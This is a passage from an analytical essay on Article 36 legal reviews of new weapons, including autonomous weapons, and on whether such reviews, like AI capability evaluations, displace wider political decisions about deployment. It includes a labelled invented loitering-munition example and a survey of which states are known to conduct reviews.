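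Humanitarian law contains standards at least as open as "reasonable care". It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" in relation to the military advantage, and no formula sets how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a bridge. The Martens Clause of the Geneva Conventions is broader still, preserving the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". A reviewer who applied it to a drone that selects human targets would have to ask whether the public conscience tolerates a machine doing so. Goussac and Liivoja reserve a very similar question for states, but a review could also include it, even if reviewers seldom use the clause this way.

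A reviewer who must consider all applicable international law has no obvious reason to skip the Martens Clause. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) leaves both the clause and ethical concerns out of its legal analysis, but only to limit the scope of that paper, and it lists the clause separately from the ethical concerns.

The objection therefore refutes the strong version of the argument, in which reviewers apply rules and leave moral judgment to others, but a weaker version still holds. A reviewer can interpret an open standard but cannot add a rule because it would be desirable, such as a fixed limit on how many hours an autonomous weapon may operate. More importantly, the interpretation applies to only one state's weapons. Another state's reviewer may interpret the public conscience differently, and because governments keep most reviews secret,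 the findings do not develop into shared law as published judgments do.

Goussac and Liivoja's wording fits the weaker version. They conclude that a national review process "alone" cannot resolve international normative questions. On this reading, their conclusion depends more on who is deciding than on the difference between applying rules and making them. Governments could ease even this limit somewhat by publishing the standards their reviewers apply, as Goussac and Liivoja suggest, because states could then at least see where their interpretations differ.

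The distinction between applying rules and making them fits the AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot set terms for their release, but not a developer that interprets its own standards, as OpenAI does when it decides whether it has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. A developer's review can answer normative questions, but that does not give the company any better standing to answer them for everyone else.

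## The case that reviews displace the wider decision

Goussac and Liivoja think a review cannot answer the larger question of whether to deploy a system. A harsher view is that the review makes anyone less likely to answer it. A minister who can say that a weapon passed its legal review, or a company that can publish a model's test results, appears to have settled the question. If nobody has, even a correct finding can do harm, because people who might have objected believe the matter is closed. On this view, a more rigorous review would not help much, and might do more harm because its finding would be more convincing.

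### Minor's argument about autonomous weapons

In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing paper for the campaign group Article 36, Minor (2016) set out most of the steps in this argument. Diplomats were about to discuss autonomous weapons at a CCW meeting in Geneva, and several states had proposed better national reviews as a response. Minor disagreed with Britain's claim that the review process was "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing".

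Minor first argues that only a state considering an autonomous weapon will review it. That state need not publish the result or even disclose that a review is under way, and other governments have no formal way to object. Yet Minor expects these weapons to affect people far beyond the countries that deploy them. Governments could agree on good practice for reviews, but each state that wanted the weapon would still decide for itself.

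The review also tends to come late. A state can work on autonomous weapons until it chooses to review one, and by then it may already have decided to research or buy that weapon. Minor objects that this treats the development of such weapons as inevitable, despite considerable opposition to allowing it at all. This criticism applies better to practice than to the treaty, which requires a review from the study stage. But even an early review would cover only whether the weapon is lawful.

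Reviewers usually examine one weapon at a time, whereas Minor is concerned with a general shift in human control over force, which several technologies together make possible. A ministry might approve a gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator, then a version that fires at vehicles, and later one that stays active for days over a wide area. Each might be lawful in its expected use, yet no one would have had to decide how much control people should give up. Minor adds that each approval can become a precedent for the next, so a state may authorise weapons that it would have rejected if it had considered the whole development at the start. Such a precedent probably has little force outside the government that set it, since Minor accepts that national reviews set no legal standard for other states.

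Choices about the future of warfare then pass to small review teams made up mostly of lawyers. Minor objects that these teams may not understand complex technical systems, and that they lack the standing to make such choices. Minor thinks governments should make these choices together, in negotiations for which their publics can hold them to account. A ministry could remedy the lack of technical understanding by hiring engineers, but that would not give the teams the standing to decide.

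Minor wants states to keep reviewing weapons. The paper calls reviews a "vital mechanism" and recommends that diplomats discuss reviews of all weapons separately from the talks on autonomous weapons. It mostly describes what could happen if states relied on reviews, not what had happened. Anyone who claims that reviews do harm has to explain how a correct finding could make people less likely to make the wider decision. Minor's paper and later writing on AI suggest four ways this could happen, and older work on auditing and regulation helps to explain them.

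### Substitution

Substitution occurs when people read a pass as permission to deploy, although nobody has decided that the system is acceptable.

In most industries, an evaluation checks a product against a standard that people have already agreed on. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that AI evaluations, including capability tests, come before any such agreement and are then used in its place. Companies and officials talk about evaluations as if they were standards, so a good result looks like compliance even though nobody has agreed what the system should comply with. Without an agreed standard, a company can also choose the tests that suit it. Abdu and Jacobs point out that in June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made evaluations central to its work.

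Other writers also describe people treating test scores as conclusions about safety. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that scores on standard tests can become "de facto deployment justifications". It uses "evaluation deception" for results that are valid in a narrow test but that people take as evidence of broader safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on an online forum, says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic present their results as showing that their models are not too dangerous, but usually do not explain why, even when a model appears to have done well on tests of biological or cyber skills. If this is accurate, outsiders see the scores and the conclusion without the reasoning that should connect them.

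Samadi (2026) reads developers' documents differently, arguing in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that a safety framework makes people's judgment easier to examine but does not decide anything by itself. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires a record of any risk its executives accept after safeguards are applied. A review of this kind could expose the wider decision instead of hiding it. But outsiders benefit only if they can see the record, and Samadi acknowledges that the summary published with a model may show them the outcome without all the evidence behind it.

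### Narrowing

Narrowing occurs when people discuss only the dangers that a review tests.

In 1994, Michael Power, who taught accounting at the London School of Economics, described something similar in British public services. Auditors who checked whether a service gave value for money tended to favour efficiency and economy, which they could measure, over effectiveness, which was more ambiguous and depended on local circumstances. In *Besieged by number-crunchers*, Power concluded that Britain had extended "a narrow conception of audit" and let it displace other kinds of accountability.

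In *Technologies of Humility*, Sheila Jasanoff (2003), a scholar of science and policy, identifies a comparable weakness in the methods governments use to predict risk, which she calls "peripheral blindness". Experts concentrate on known and well-defined risks, and their technical skill gives the false impression that they have considered every risk. Toxicologists, for instance, kept refining their tests of single chemicals, although people are ordinarily exposed to many at once. Combined exposures were too messy to analyse, so officials tended to treat them as irrelevant. Minor's objection to reviewing one weapon at a time is similar. Just as chemicals that are safe separately can be harmful together, a series of lawful weapons can add up to a loss of human control that no single review would have revealed.

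Companies list child safety, bias and elections among the subjects of their AI safety work. People disagree about these subjects on moral and political grounds, and Abdu and Jacobs argue that evaluations reduce the disagreements to technical problems. A developer can measure how often a model repeats a stereotype, but the score does not show whether a school should use the model at all.

A narrow test need not limit the wider debate, but it does harm when people who have a good answer to a limited question stop asking the others. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that testers cannot establish from a model's behaviour that it has no hidden objectives, but accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for more limited properties, including demographic bias.

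### Delegation

Delegation occurs when experts settle a political matter in the course of a technical or legal review.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, and society's decision-makers should then determine how much of it people should bear. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the decision-makers' role because governments have not set limits. They want military AI assessed against limits that a society has accepted, as nuclear systems were, and do not object to expert reviews as such.

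*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers some support for this charge. It found no evidence that one developer had asked the public what level of risk it would accept, or had sought regulators' views on that question. The developer may have done so without mentioning it in its documents, but a company that had consulted the public would have good reason to mention it.

Jasanoff's work suggests that Starr's division of labour is too neat. Before anyone can measure air pollution, an advisory committee may have to define a "fine" particle, or the "maximally-exposed person" whose risk the regulator will calculate. Jasanoff regards such definitions as both scientific and normative, meaning they involve judgments about what ought to be. A tester makes a similar choice when deciding how much training a "novice" may have before trying to make a biological agent. If experts present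 these choices as objective, they prevent anyone else from debating them.

Expert methods also make some objections hard to raise. Jasanoff describes "high entry barriers" against legitimate positions that people cannot express in the experts' terms. Someone who believes that no machine should choose a human target, for example, can say little in a review built around error rates. Inviting the public to take part may not solve this. Jasanoff warns that people may join too late to propose alternatives, and that having to argue within a risk assessment may still exclude more radical criticisms.

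### Delay

Delay occurs when governments or campaigners work on improving reviews instead of agreeing rules.

Minor warned in 2016 that better national reviews would take much time and effort and divert resources from negotiating an agreement. States had created the CCW partly because the general provisions of Additional Protocol I were so broad that states wanted a separate forum for banning particular weapons. Minor argued that the CCW would defeat its purpose if it fell back on national reviews.

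Power's work suggests why the effort to improve reviews might never end. He describes auditing as "largely invulnerable to failure", because people respond to a failed audit by asking for more auditing. Few questioned the role of audit after the collapse of the bank BCCI and of Robert Maxwell's business empire, even though auditors had checked both. Similarly, if a capability test misses a dangerous ability, people will probably propose a better test before they ask whether the decision should have depended so heavily on a test.

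*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes the charge of delay most directly. It argues that evaluations are useful only if the law stops companies from deploying dangerous systems, and that work on evaluations "crowd[s] out" the effort to pass such laws. The adviser also accuses evaluators of reversing the burden of proof by letting a company continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. That criticism applies to some testing arrangements but not to testing itself, because the rule attached to a test determines who bears the burden. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for instance, put the burden on the company.

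Abdu and Jacobs say that companies can use the comparison with standards to "delay or defeat regulation". Their example is Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asked for money to develop it. They read this as a case for postponing regulation, but the passage they quote is weak evidence for that. Amodei wanted the research so that a testing and auditing regime would work, and someone could want both the research and the regime soon.

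### Replies to the charge

A ministry that stopped reviewing weapons would still buy them, and a company that stopped testing models would still release them. Ending the reviews would not start a public debate and may leave no scrutiny at all. Power concedes much of this, writing that without strict outside oversight there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. A critic could answer that officials with no finding to cite would have to defend a deployment on its merits, but they would have to do so only if somebody demanded it, and outsiders can't question a weapons programme they have never heard of.

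Power's argument also does not fully fit these reviews. He described auditing as shifting power from people who do things, such as doctors and teachers, to people who police them. Weapons reviewers and a developer's own testers usually work for the organisation that wants the system, so they are more likely to lend it credibility than to take power from it. Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* notes how widely Power's terms have spread through the social sciences and journalism. Their popularity makes it tempting to apply them to any check, whoever carries it out.

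Reviews can also produce knowledge that a wider debate needs. The ICRC suggested in 2015 that states could draw on their reviews of existing weapons with autonomous functions when setting international limits, because the reviews would show how states had kept those weapons lawful. Minor agrees, but observes that states had mostly offered to share their procedures, not their findings. Capability tests can also inform opponents of AI development. In *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance*, PauseAI calls for a global halt to developing increasingly powerful models and would use evaluations to determine when the halt should begin.

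Several readers replied to the ControlAI adviser that lawmakers find it difficult to require a test that nobody has developed. One compared AI with medicines. In 1962 the US government began requiring manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. This reader credited the change both to public outcry over a disaster and to the groundwork laid by earlier regulation. If AI follows that course, work on testing would bring binding rules closer rather than delay them.

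The most serious difficulty is that displacement is a causal claim. A review displaced a decision only if somebody would have made that decision, or made it more carefully, without the review. But governments and companies have other reasons to avoid such decisions. A state that expects autonomous weapons to give it a military advantage would probably resist a treaty whether or not it reviewed them, and a company that fears a competitor has its own reason to release a model quickly. For them, the review may be only an excuse. It can still do harm if it satisfies legislators or allies who would otherwise have insisted on a decision, but anyone who claims this has to show that it satisfied them.

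### What evidence would count

It would be evidence that reviews displace the wider decision if ministers or executives answered ethical or political objections by saying that the system had passed its review. Such answers might be only rhetoric, so internal records would be more persuasive, especially if they showed that leaders asked few further questions after learning the result. It would be evidence against displacement if leaders refused to deploy systems that had passed, for reasons the review did not cover.

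Researchers could check whether reviews narrow discussion by comparing what people discussed before and after a review became the main procedure. If objections that reviewers cannot test disappeared from official meetings but remained common elsewhere, the claim would have some support. A decline everywhere would be harder to interpret, because people might have resolved the objections or lost interest in them.

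Delegation is easier to establish, because an investigator can trace who chose or interpreted a criterion and whether anyone with political authority approved the choice. A decision would count as delegated if a small team adopted the interpretation that determined the result and nobody accountable to the public reconsidered it. Public consultation, or a limit set by the legislature itself, would be evidence against delegation. Even in a clear case, people could still disagree about whether the experts should have had that power, since legislatures deliberately leave many decisions to specialists.

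Delay is the hardest of these effects to demonstrate. The absence of a treaty years after governments began discussing reviews proves little, because they might have failed to agree anyway. Better evidence would be records showing that negotiators or funders moved time and money from rules to reviews, or that governments once willing to support new rules later gave improved reviews as their reason for waiting. If lawmakers instead based binding rules on methods that reviewers had developed, the reviews would have helped produce the decision that critics say they delay.

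## What the legal test in a weapons review covers and leaves out

Article 36 prescribes no method for a weapons review, and Sanders and Copeland noted in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020) that states had no standard methods or protocols. The law still suggests an order for the review. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006), the ICRC advises reviewers to check first whether the particular weapon is banned and then to apply the general rules that cover all weapons. Buchan describes the same sequence.

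### The steps in order

The reviewer first checks whether a treaty bans this type of weapon. Treaties ban poison, biological and chemical weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, among others. Each treaty binds only the states that have joined it. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey of nine countries, reports that New Zealand checks munitions against the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, whereas US policy treated cluster munitions as legitimate weapons. Customary law also bans some weapons, such as those that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect. Some bans are narrow. For example, the laser ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

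If no specific ban applies, the reviewer asks whether the weapon is of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This rule protects soldiers, even though an enemy may lawfully kill them. The ICRC suggests looking at the size of the wounds, the likely death rate and any disfigurement particular to the design. For unfamiliar kinds of injury, it also suggests asking whether a reasonably equipped field hospital could treat them. The reviewer weighs these effects against the military advantage. States generally agree that suffering with no military purpose breaks the rule, but they differ on how to weigh suffering against advantage, and only some consider whether another weapon would achieve the same purpose with less suffering. The answer can also depend on the target. Buchan explains that the rule limits incendiary weapons only when forces use them against people, so a reviewer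 could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for attacking empty buildings and vehicles.

The next step is to decide whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, which it is if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. A rifle passes this test even though a soldier could fire it carelessly. The ICRC lists the evidence to consider: the accuracy and failure rate of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and how far it endangers civilians after it has served its military purpose. But Dutch officials told SIPRI that, although they consider problems with targeting, they usually leave reliability out of the legal review because the ministry examines it when choosing what to buy. They described those purchasing checks as mainly protecting the army's own soldiers and budget, so the checks may not include the tests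 that would reveal a danger to civilians.

The reviewer then considers whether the weapon is intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, which Additional Protocol I forbids. The damage must be all three, so few small weapons could break this rule. The ICRC's questions include how long the damage would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The United States appears to have objected persistently to the customary form of the rule. The three questions on its own standard list cover superfluous injury, indiscriminate effects and specific bans, but not the environment.

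The last step requires the most judgment. Soldiers must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions. Whether they have done so depends on the facts at the time. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who hears a rustle in dense woodland and fires into it. Her attack is probably indiscriminate if she knows nothing else, but probably not if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from those trees. A reviewer cannot make that judgment years ahead, but can ask whether the weapon would make it harder for a commander to comply. Germany looks for "a sufficiently broad range of meaningful operational scenarios" in which its forces could use the weapon lawfully, so one improbable lawful use would not be enough.

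The United States leaves more to the commander. It told SIPRI that questions of targeting generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful. In a US statement quoted in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a page from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, lawyers first review the weapon and later review each operation that uses it. This division makes sense when a person chooses the target during the operation. But in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Borgesano argue that when software makes the targeting assessment by itself, reviewers should apply the targeting rules to it in advance.

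### What "lawful with conditions" permits

Dutch reviewers can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it. By 2017 they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Sweden's reviewers can also urge the agency that wants the weapon to change its design or limit its use. A review therefore usually produces a description of how forces may use the weapon, which can look like permission to field it.

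Even after a weapon passes legal review, other officials still have to decide whether to buy it and put it into service. German reviewers told SIPRI that they can settle the matter on legal grounds alone in only a few cases, such as an absolute ban. Otherwise, they supply criteria for a decision that also depends on political, military and financial factors. In its answers to SIPRI, the U.S. Department of Defense (2017) cited a case from the First World War in which Army lawyers found new armour-piercing ammunition lawful, but pilots hesitated to use it because they feared how the Germans would treat them if captured.

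An unfavourable finding should carry more weight than a favourable one, as Goussac and Liivoja also argue. The ICRC finds it difficult to justify acquiring a weapon without a favourable finding. In practice, reviewers' power varies by country. New Zealand cannot bring a weapon that fails the review into service, and its system has no appeal. In Belgium, Norway and Sweden, the findings are advisory. Norway's defence minister may in principle set them aside, although they carry significant weight.

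Conditions also have to reach the people who use the weapon. In the Netherlands, they go into operating instructions or directives that bind the armed forces. A US reviewing lawyer generally cannot impose conditions alone, but can advise that the army needs particular training or rules of engagement. According to Buchan, participants at a 2023 expert meeting wanted the users of autonomous weapons and their legal advisers to know the conditions that a reviewer had assumed, such as the expected threat and command arrangements. Without that information, a commander could unknowingly use a weapon in circumstances that its approval did not cover.

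Buchan considers informing commanders one of the main purposes of a review, which he calls a "dyadic process" because it links the reviewer and the commander. He applies the idea to Where's Daddy?, Israeli software that tracks suspected militants to their homes. Because the system leads forces to attack people where their families and neighbours live, Buchan thinks the review must warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian deaths and require a careful estimate before each strike. It should also prompt them to consider waiting until fewer civilians are present or using a smaller munition. Such guidance can protect a state from responsibility for unlawful attacks and its soldiers from prosecution.

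Guidance of this kind is more useful than a finding of legality alone, but it depends on the reviewer understanding the weapon. Buchan notes that when nobody can explain why an AI system distinguished soldiers from civilians in its tests, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". A reviewer in that position might restrict the weapon to defensive use, to stable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. If such limits prove impossible or inadequate, Buchan says, the reviewer may have to conclude that the state cannot deploy the weapon.

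### Where states' criteria differ

Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that applies to the state, but not all reviewers interpret this the same way. The table shows what Boulanin and Verbruggen learned from questionnaires they sent to nine governments. Their survey dates from December 2017, so some procedures may have changed. Britain's entry on future law comes from its 2004 military manual, as quoted by the ICRC. A dash means the survey has no specific information on that point.

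| Country | Human rights law | Likely future law | Ethics, humanity and public conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Yes, especially the right to life | No | Reviewers keep the Martens Clause in mind, without a separate step |
| Germany | – (humanitarian law is the main criterion) | – | – |
| Netherlands | Where it gives specific guidance on weapons | – | To some degree, not always by name |
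| New Zealand | – | Yes | No specific step for the Martens Clause |
| Norway | – | Rules likely to bind Norway soon | Ethical concerns |
| Sweden | Yes | – | – |
| Switzerland | Sometimes, for weapons with a possible law-enforcement use | – | – |
| United Kingdom | Where applicable | Yes | Humanity, as a principle of humanitarian law |
| United States | Not usually | – | – |

The result of a review could depend on which bodies of law the reviewer considers. Buchan describes a system for mass surveillance of a city during a war. Humanitarian law permits armies to gather information, but human rights law may protect the residents' privacy, so a reviewer who considers only humanitarian law could miss the main legal problem.

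States that consider future law mostly want to avoid paying for a weapon that they will soon be unable to use. Buchan regards considering future law as a matter of policy that Article 36 does not require. This is hard to do for autonomous weapons while states still disagree about whether to negotiate a treaty. A New Zealand reviewer would have to guess what a treaty might contain and when it might arrive, whereas a Belgian reviewer would apply the law as it stood.

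The widest disagreement is over the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience. The ICRC would have reviewers apply it when they find no other relevant rule, and considers that a weapon could violate the clause even if it broke no other rule. Buchan finds too little support for this in what states do and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules, but accepts that the stronger reading would severely constrain AI weapons that autonomously target people. Whether reviewers can reject such a weapon on moral grounds therefore depends partly on which reading their government has adopted.

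Some evidence of state practice is more recent than the 2017 survey. Australia, which the survey did not include, published a guide in April 2024. According to Buchan, it allows reviewers to find a weapon "generally lawful" and attach considerations for its use. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 at which government experts presented their national practice. The meeting was the third in a series that began in Sydney in 2023. The United States now requires a legal review of modified weapons as well as new ones.

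### An invented example

Suppose an army wants to buy a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The weapon and its figures are invented. Software called an image classifier sorts what the drone's camera sees into military targets, including vehicles and soldiers, and everything else. The classifier is right 97% of the time in clear-weather trials and 88% of the time in rain or fog. After launch the munition can strike without further approval, although an operator can call it off.

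No treaty bans loitering munitions or autonomous weapons as a class. The reviewer confirms that the warhead's steel fragments show up on X-rays and checks that the drone cannot lie on the ground until somebody comes near, since that might make it an anti-personnel mine. The drone passes the first step. Its blast and fragments cause wounds that army surgeons already know how to treat and that are no worse than those from a comparable shell, so it passes the second step too, and the classifier has not yet affected either result.

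The classifier's accuracy matters at the third step, because the munition must be able to attack military targets without striking civilians indiscriminately. How reassuring 97% accuracy is depends on how many of the people and vehicles below are civilian. Suppose the munition sees 1,000 people and vehicles near the front, 900 military and 100 civilian, and is equally accurate with both. It correctly marks 873 as targets and wrongly marks 3, so about 0.3% of its targets are civilian. Over a town where only 20 of the 1,000 are military, it correctly marks about 19 and wrongly marks about 29, so 60% of its targets are civilian at the same accuracy. In fog, where the classifier is less accurate, the civilian share rises to about 1.5% near the front and 87% over the town.

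The reviewer has no legal threshold to compare these results with, because humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate for an autonomous weapon. The ICRC only lists accuracy and failure rates among the things to consider. States can agree to put numbers into law, such as the 400-gram minimum for explosive projectiles in the St Petersburg Declaration, or adopt them as policy. A 2008 US policy required that, after 2018, American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. But a single accuracy figure would make a poor rule for the invented munition, since 97% accuracy could be tolerable in one place and disastrous in another.

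The reviewer decides that the munition is not inherently indiscriminate, because forces can direct it at military targets in at least one realistic setting. A reviewer in another country could look at the same trials and disagree, especially if that country expected to fight mostly in towns. The fourth step is easy, because a small warhead will not cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

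The army expects to use the munition along a rural front, where most civilians have left but some farmers remain. The reviewer notices that the trials included no wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects from attack. The reviewer finds the munition lawful if the army uses it only in clear weather and away from populated areas, limits each flight to an hour, and has an operator watch the camera throughout and approve any strike on a person. Commanders must still judge before each launch whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

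This finding does not settle whether a machine should select people as targets at all. The reviewer required an operator's approval because nobody had tested whether the classifier could recognise surrender. If later trials showed that it could, a new reviewer might drop the condition, and the munition would then select and kill people on its own. This could happen even if no minister or parliament had ever considered whether it was right.

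Several other matters also stay undecided:

- whether the army needs the munition, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere;
- who should answer for a death that the classifier's mistake causes;
- whether buying it would encourage rival states or armed groups to acquire similar weapons;
- how many mistaken strikes the public would accept over a whole war, even if each launch were lawful.

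A government could ask its reviewers for advice on some of these points, as the Dutch and Norwegian systems partly allow.

### When an update needs a new review

The finding applies to the version of the munition that went through the trials. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and technical experts discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough point out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that forces may need to update their targeting software within hours to keep up with such tricks.

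Under the US Army's rules, if soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office must review the weapon again. McKee and Colclough think this office cannot keep pace with a war like the one in Ukraine. They suggest letting lawyers in the field conduct preliminary reviews, or approving a basic system centrally and leaving later modifications to regional commands. They also suggest using AI to sort requests for review. They want the army to decide when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires a new review, but they do not propose an answer.

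Other proposals differ slightly on when a weapon needs a new review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, from December 2025, borrows a standard from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Significant changes would require a new review, but minor ones that do not alter a system's operational effects would not. Vestner and Borgesano concede that the two are difficult to distinguish in practice. Buchan, whose test is material change, rejects continuous review of AI weapons, whereas Australia's guide extends the review of autonomous weapons into their time in service. The ICRC would also reopen a review when there is new evidence about a weapon's performance, even if nobody has modified the weapon.

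Suppose the supplier of the invented munition retrains its classifier on pictures of disguised tanks. The new version might also mistake tractors carrying hay for tanks, although the update looks minor because the warhead, range and intended use stay the same. Nobody can tell whether the munition's effects have changed without repeating the trials. Those trials are a large part of a new review, so the army may have to do much of a review just to learn whether the rules require one.

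An army could reduce the delay by keeping a standard set of trials ready and running it after every update. A lawyer would review the new version if it did worse than the one that passed, or if the army wanted to use it somewhere new. This seems more practical than asking officers to guess whether a change is significant. But the trials catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so if they contain no tractors, the new classifier could pass and still cause farmers to be killed.

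### The same limit in capability tests

A capability test likewise covers only the harms on its list. A model that scores low on a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon may still give dangerous medical advice or help criminals defraud pensioners. A developer's list of thresholds can omit even severe harms. Anthropic's list, for example, did not include cyber operations in 2025.

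A developer can add a missing harm to its review criteria as soon as someone identifies it, but a weapons reviewer has to wait for states to change the law.

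## How many states review weapons and what outsiders can see

About twenty states have disclosed that they review new weapons, although Article 36 requires more than 170 to conduct such reviews. No international body oversees the reviews, so every published figure is based on what governments have chosen to disclose.

### Counting the reviewers

In a 2016 post on the ICRC blog, Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, estimated that between 15 and 20 of the 174 states then party to Additional Protocol I were known to conduct their own reviews. His examples included the United States, which has never ratified the Protocol, so the number of parties known to conduct reviews was a little lower than he implied. In the same year, Minor wrote that fewer than thirty states had known review procedures and that outsiders knew little about the workings of many of them. Buchan wrote in 2026 that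 fewer than 20 countries are known to review weapons, but took the figure from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), a commentary that gives no source for it.

Jevglevskaja's 2021 book, *International Law and Weapons Review*, provides a better count because she names the states. She starts with nine that had confirmed to the Red Cross by 2006 that they had a review procedure: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. She adds Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, where she interviewed the reviewing authorities. Argentina, Denmark and Mexico had indicated during talks on unexploded munitions that they respect Article 36, and Russia, Italy and Finland had said the same during talks on autonomous weapons. Israel described its approach in 2016. She presents the total of twenty as a minimum.

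The evidence for these twenty states varies. An interview with the officials who carry out reviews is fairly good evidence that reviews take place. A diplomat's assurance is weaker evidence, especially when given in a debate about whether existing law is sufficient, because the government then has an obvious reason to say that it applies the law. Six states are on the list because of such assurances. Without them the count falls to fourteen, or fifteen if we keep Denmark, which published its regulation on reviews in 2018.

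Two of the twenty, the United States and Israel, have not joined the Protocol. The other 18 are about a tenth of the 174 parties. Jevglevskaja thinks it reasonable to assume that most states have no review procedure. She finds further support for this in India's scepticism about reviews in general, and in China's and Brazil's doubts about their value for autonomous weapons. At the March 2019 talks on those weapons, she noticed that delegates mentioned Article 36 so often that a lay listener might have thought most of their governments reviewed weapons conscientiously.

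Jevglevskaja's count appears to be the most recent that names its states. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024) described weapons review as "far from universal" in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, their report on a meeting of experts in Sydney that April, but gave no number. Singapore was one of the eight states at that meeting. It is not on Jevglevskaja's list and, according to her, is not a party to the Protocol. Singapore may review weapons too, though sending experts to a meeting does not prove that it does.

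### Procedures are not reviews

All these figures count states that have a known review procedure or say they review weapons. They do not show how many weapons those states reviewed, or how carefully. Sweden told Boulanin and Verbruggen in 2017 that its reviewers handled two or three cases a year. The Dutch commission, founded in 1978, had by then reviewed only one method of warfare.

A state can also have a well-run procedure that leaves out some of its most destructive weapons. When Germany and Britain ratified the Protocol, both declared that its new rules would not apply to nuclear weapons, so their Article 36 reviews do not cover them. Of the two, only Britain has nuclear weapons. US policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare, although military lawyers advise on them in practice.

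Somebody also has to start the review. In Sweden and the Netherlands, reviewers act when another part of the government submits a weapon to them. This works if the ministry buys its weapons centrally, but less well if soldiers and small workshops modify drones near the front. A workshop that fits a new warhead for a nearby unit may never request a review, even if national procedure requires one. The Red Cross brought lawyers, soldiers and engineers together in Kyiv in April 2026 to discuss this problem, according to HLS PILAC's *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development* (2026), a notice from a Harvard research programme on the law of armed conflict.

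The counts may make the situation look worse than it is, because Jevglevskaja's list includes the United States, Russia, France, Germany and Israel, all of which develop weapons that other countries buy. The share of the world's weapons that someone has reviewed could therefore be much larger than a tenth. Giacca said that many states without their own reviews rely on the manufacturer's information or on another state's review. Relying on these does not fulfil the buyer's own duty under Article 36, and Dutch reviewers never treat a manufacturer's assurance of legality as sufficient.

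Cost partly explains why so few states review weapons. Boulanin (2015) noted in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that testing weapons with autonomous functions takes considerable money and expertise, and that most states would have to build a procedure from nothing. These obstacles are a better reason for having no review procedure in a small army that buys rifles than in one that buys armed drones.

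### States outside the treaty

The United States has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol, so its practice does not depend on Article 36. Israel told the CCW in 2016 that it reviews weapons too. Yet an article in the legal magazine JUSTICE (2026) states that the United States, "unlike Israel", reviews weapons without having joined the Protocol. Israel's own statement is better evidence of its policy, but even for a heavily armed state, there is little on the public record to settle whether it conducts reviews at all.

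A government that reviews weapons only as a matter of policy can narrow or abandon the practice without breaking Article 36. It would lose that freedom if the duty to review weapons were part of customary law. A rule becomes customary when states follow it widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

Both elements of custom are hard to establish when most states have joined a treaty. A party that reviews a weapon may only be keeping its treaty promise, so its review may not show what the law would require without the treaty. The Protocol has more than 170 parties, which leaves few states whose conduct could show the difference. Buchan explains that international courts have sometimes avoided this difficulty, known as the Baxter paradox, by treating very wide participation in a treaty as evidence of custom. The case is stronger if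 the same duty appears in successive treaties, as this one did in 1868 and 1977. But Buchan thinks that most parties to the Protocol probably do not conduct the reviews they promised, and that the conduct of states outside it, which matters most here, provides little evidence of custom. Among those states, only the United States and Israel are known to review weapons. The United States denies that Article 36 reflects custom, and Israel has stopped short of saying that it does.

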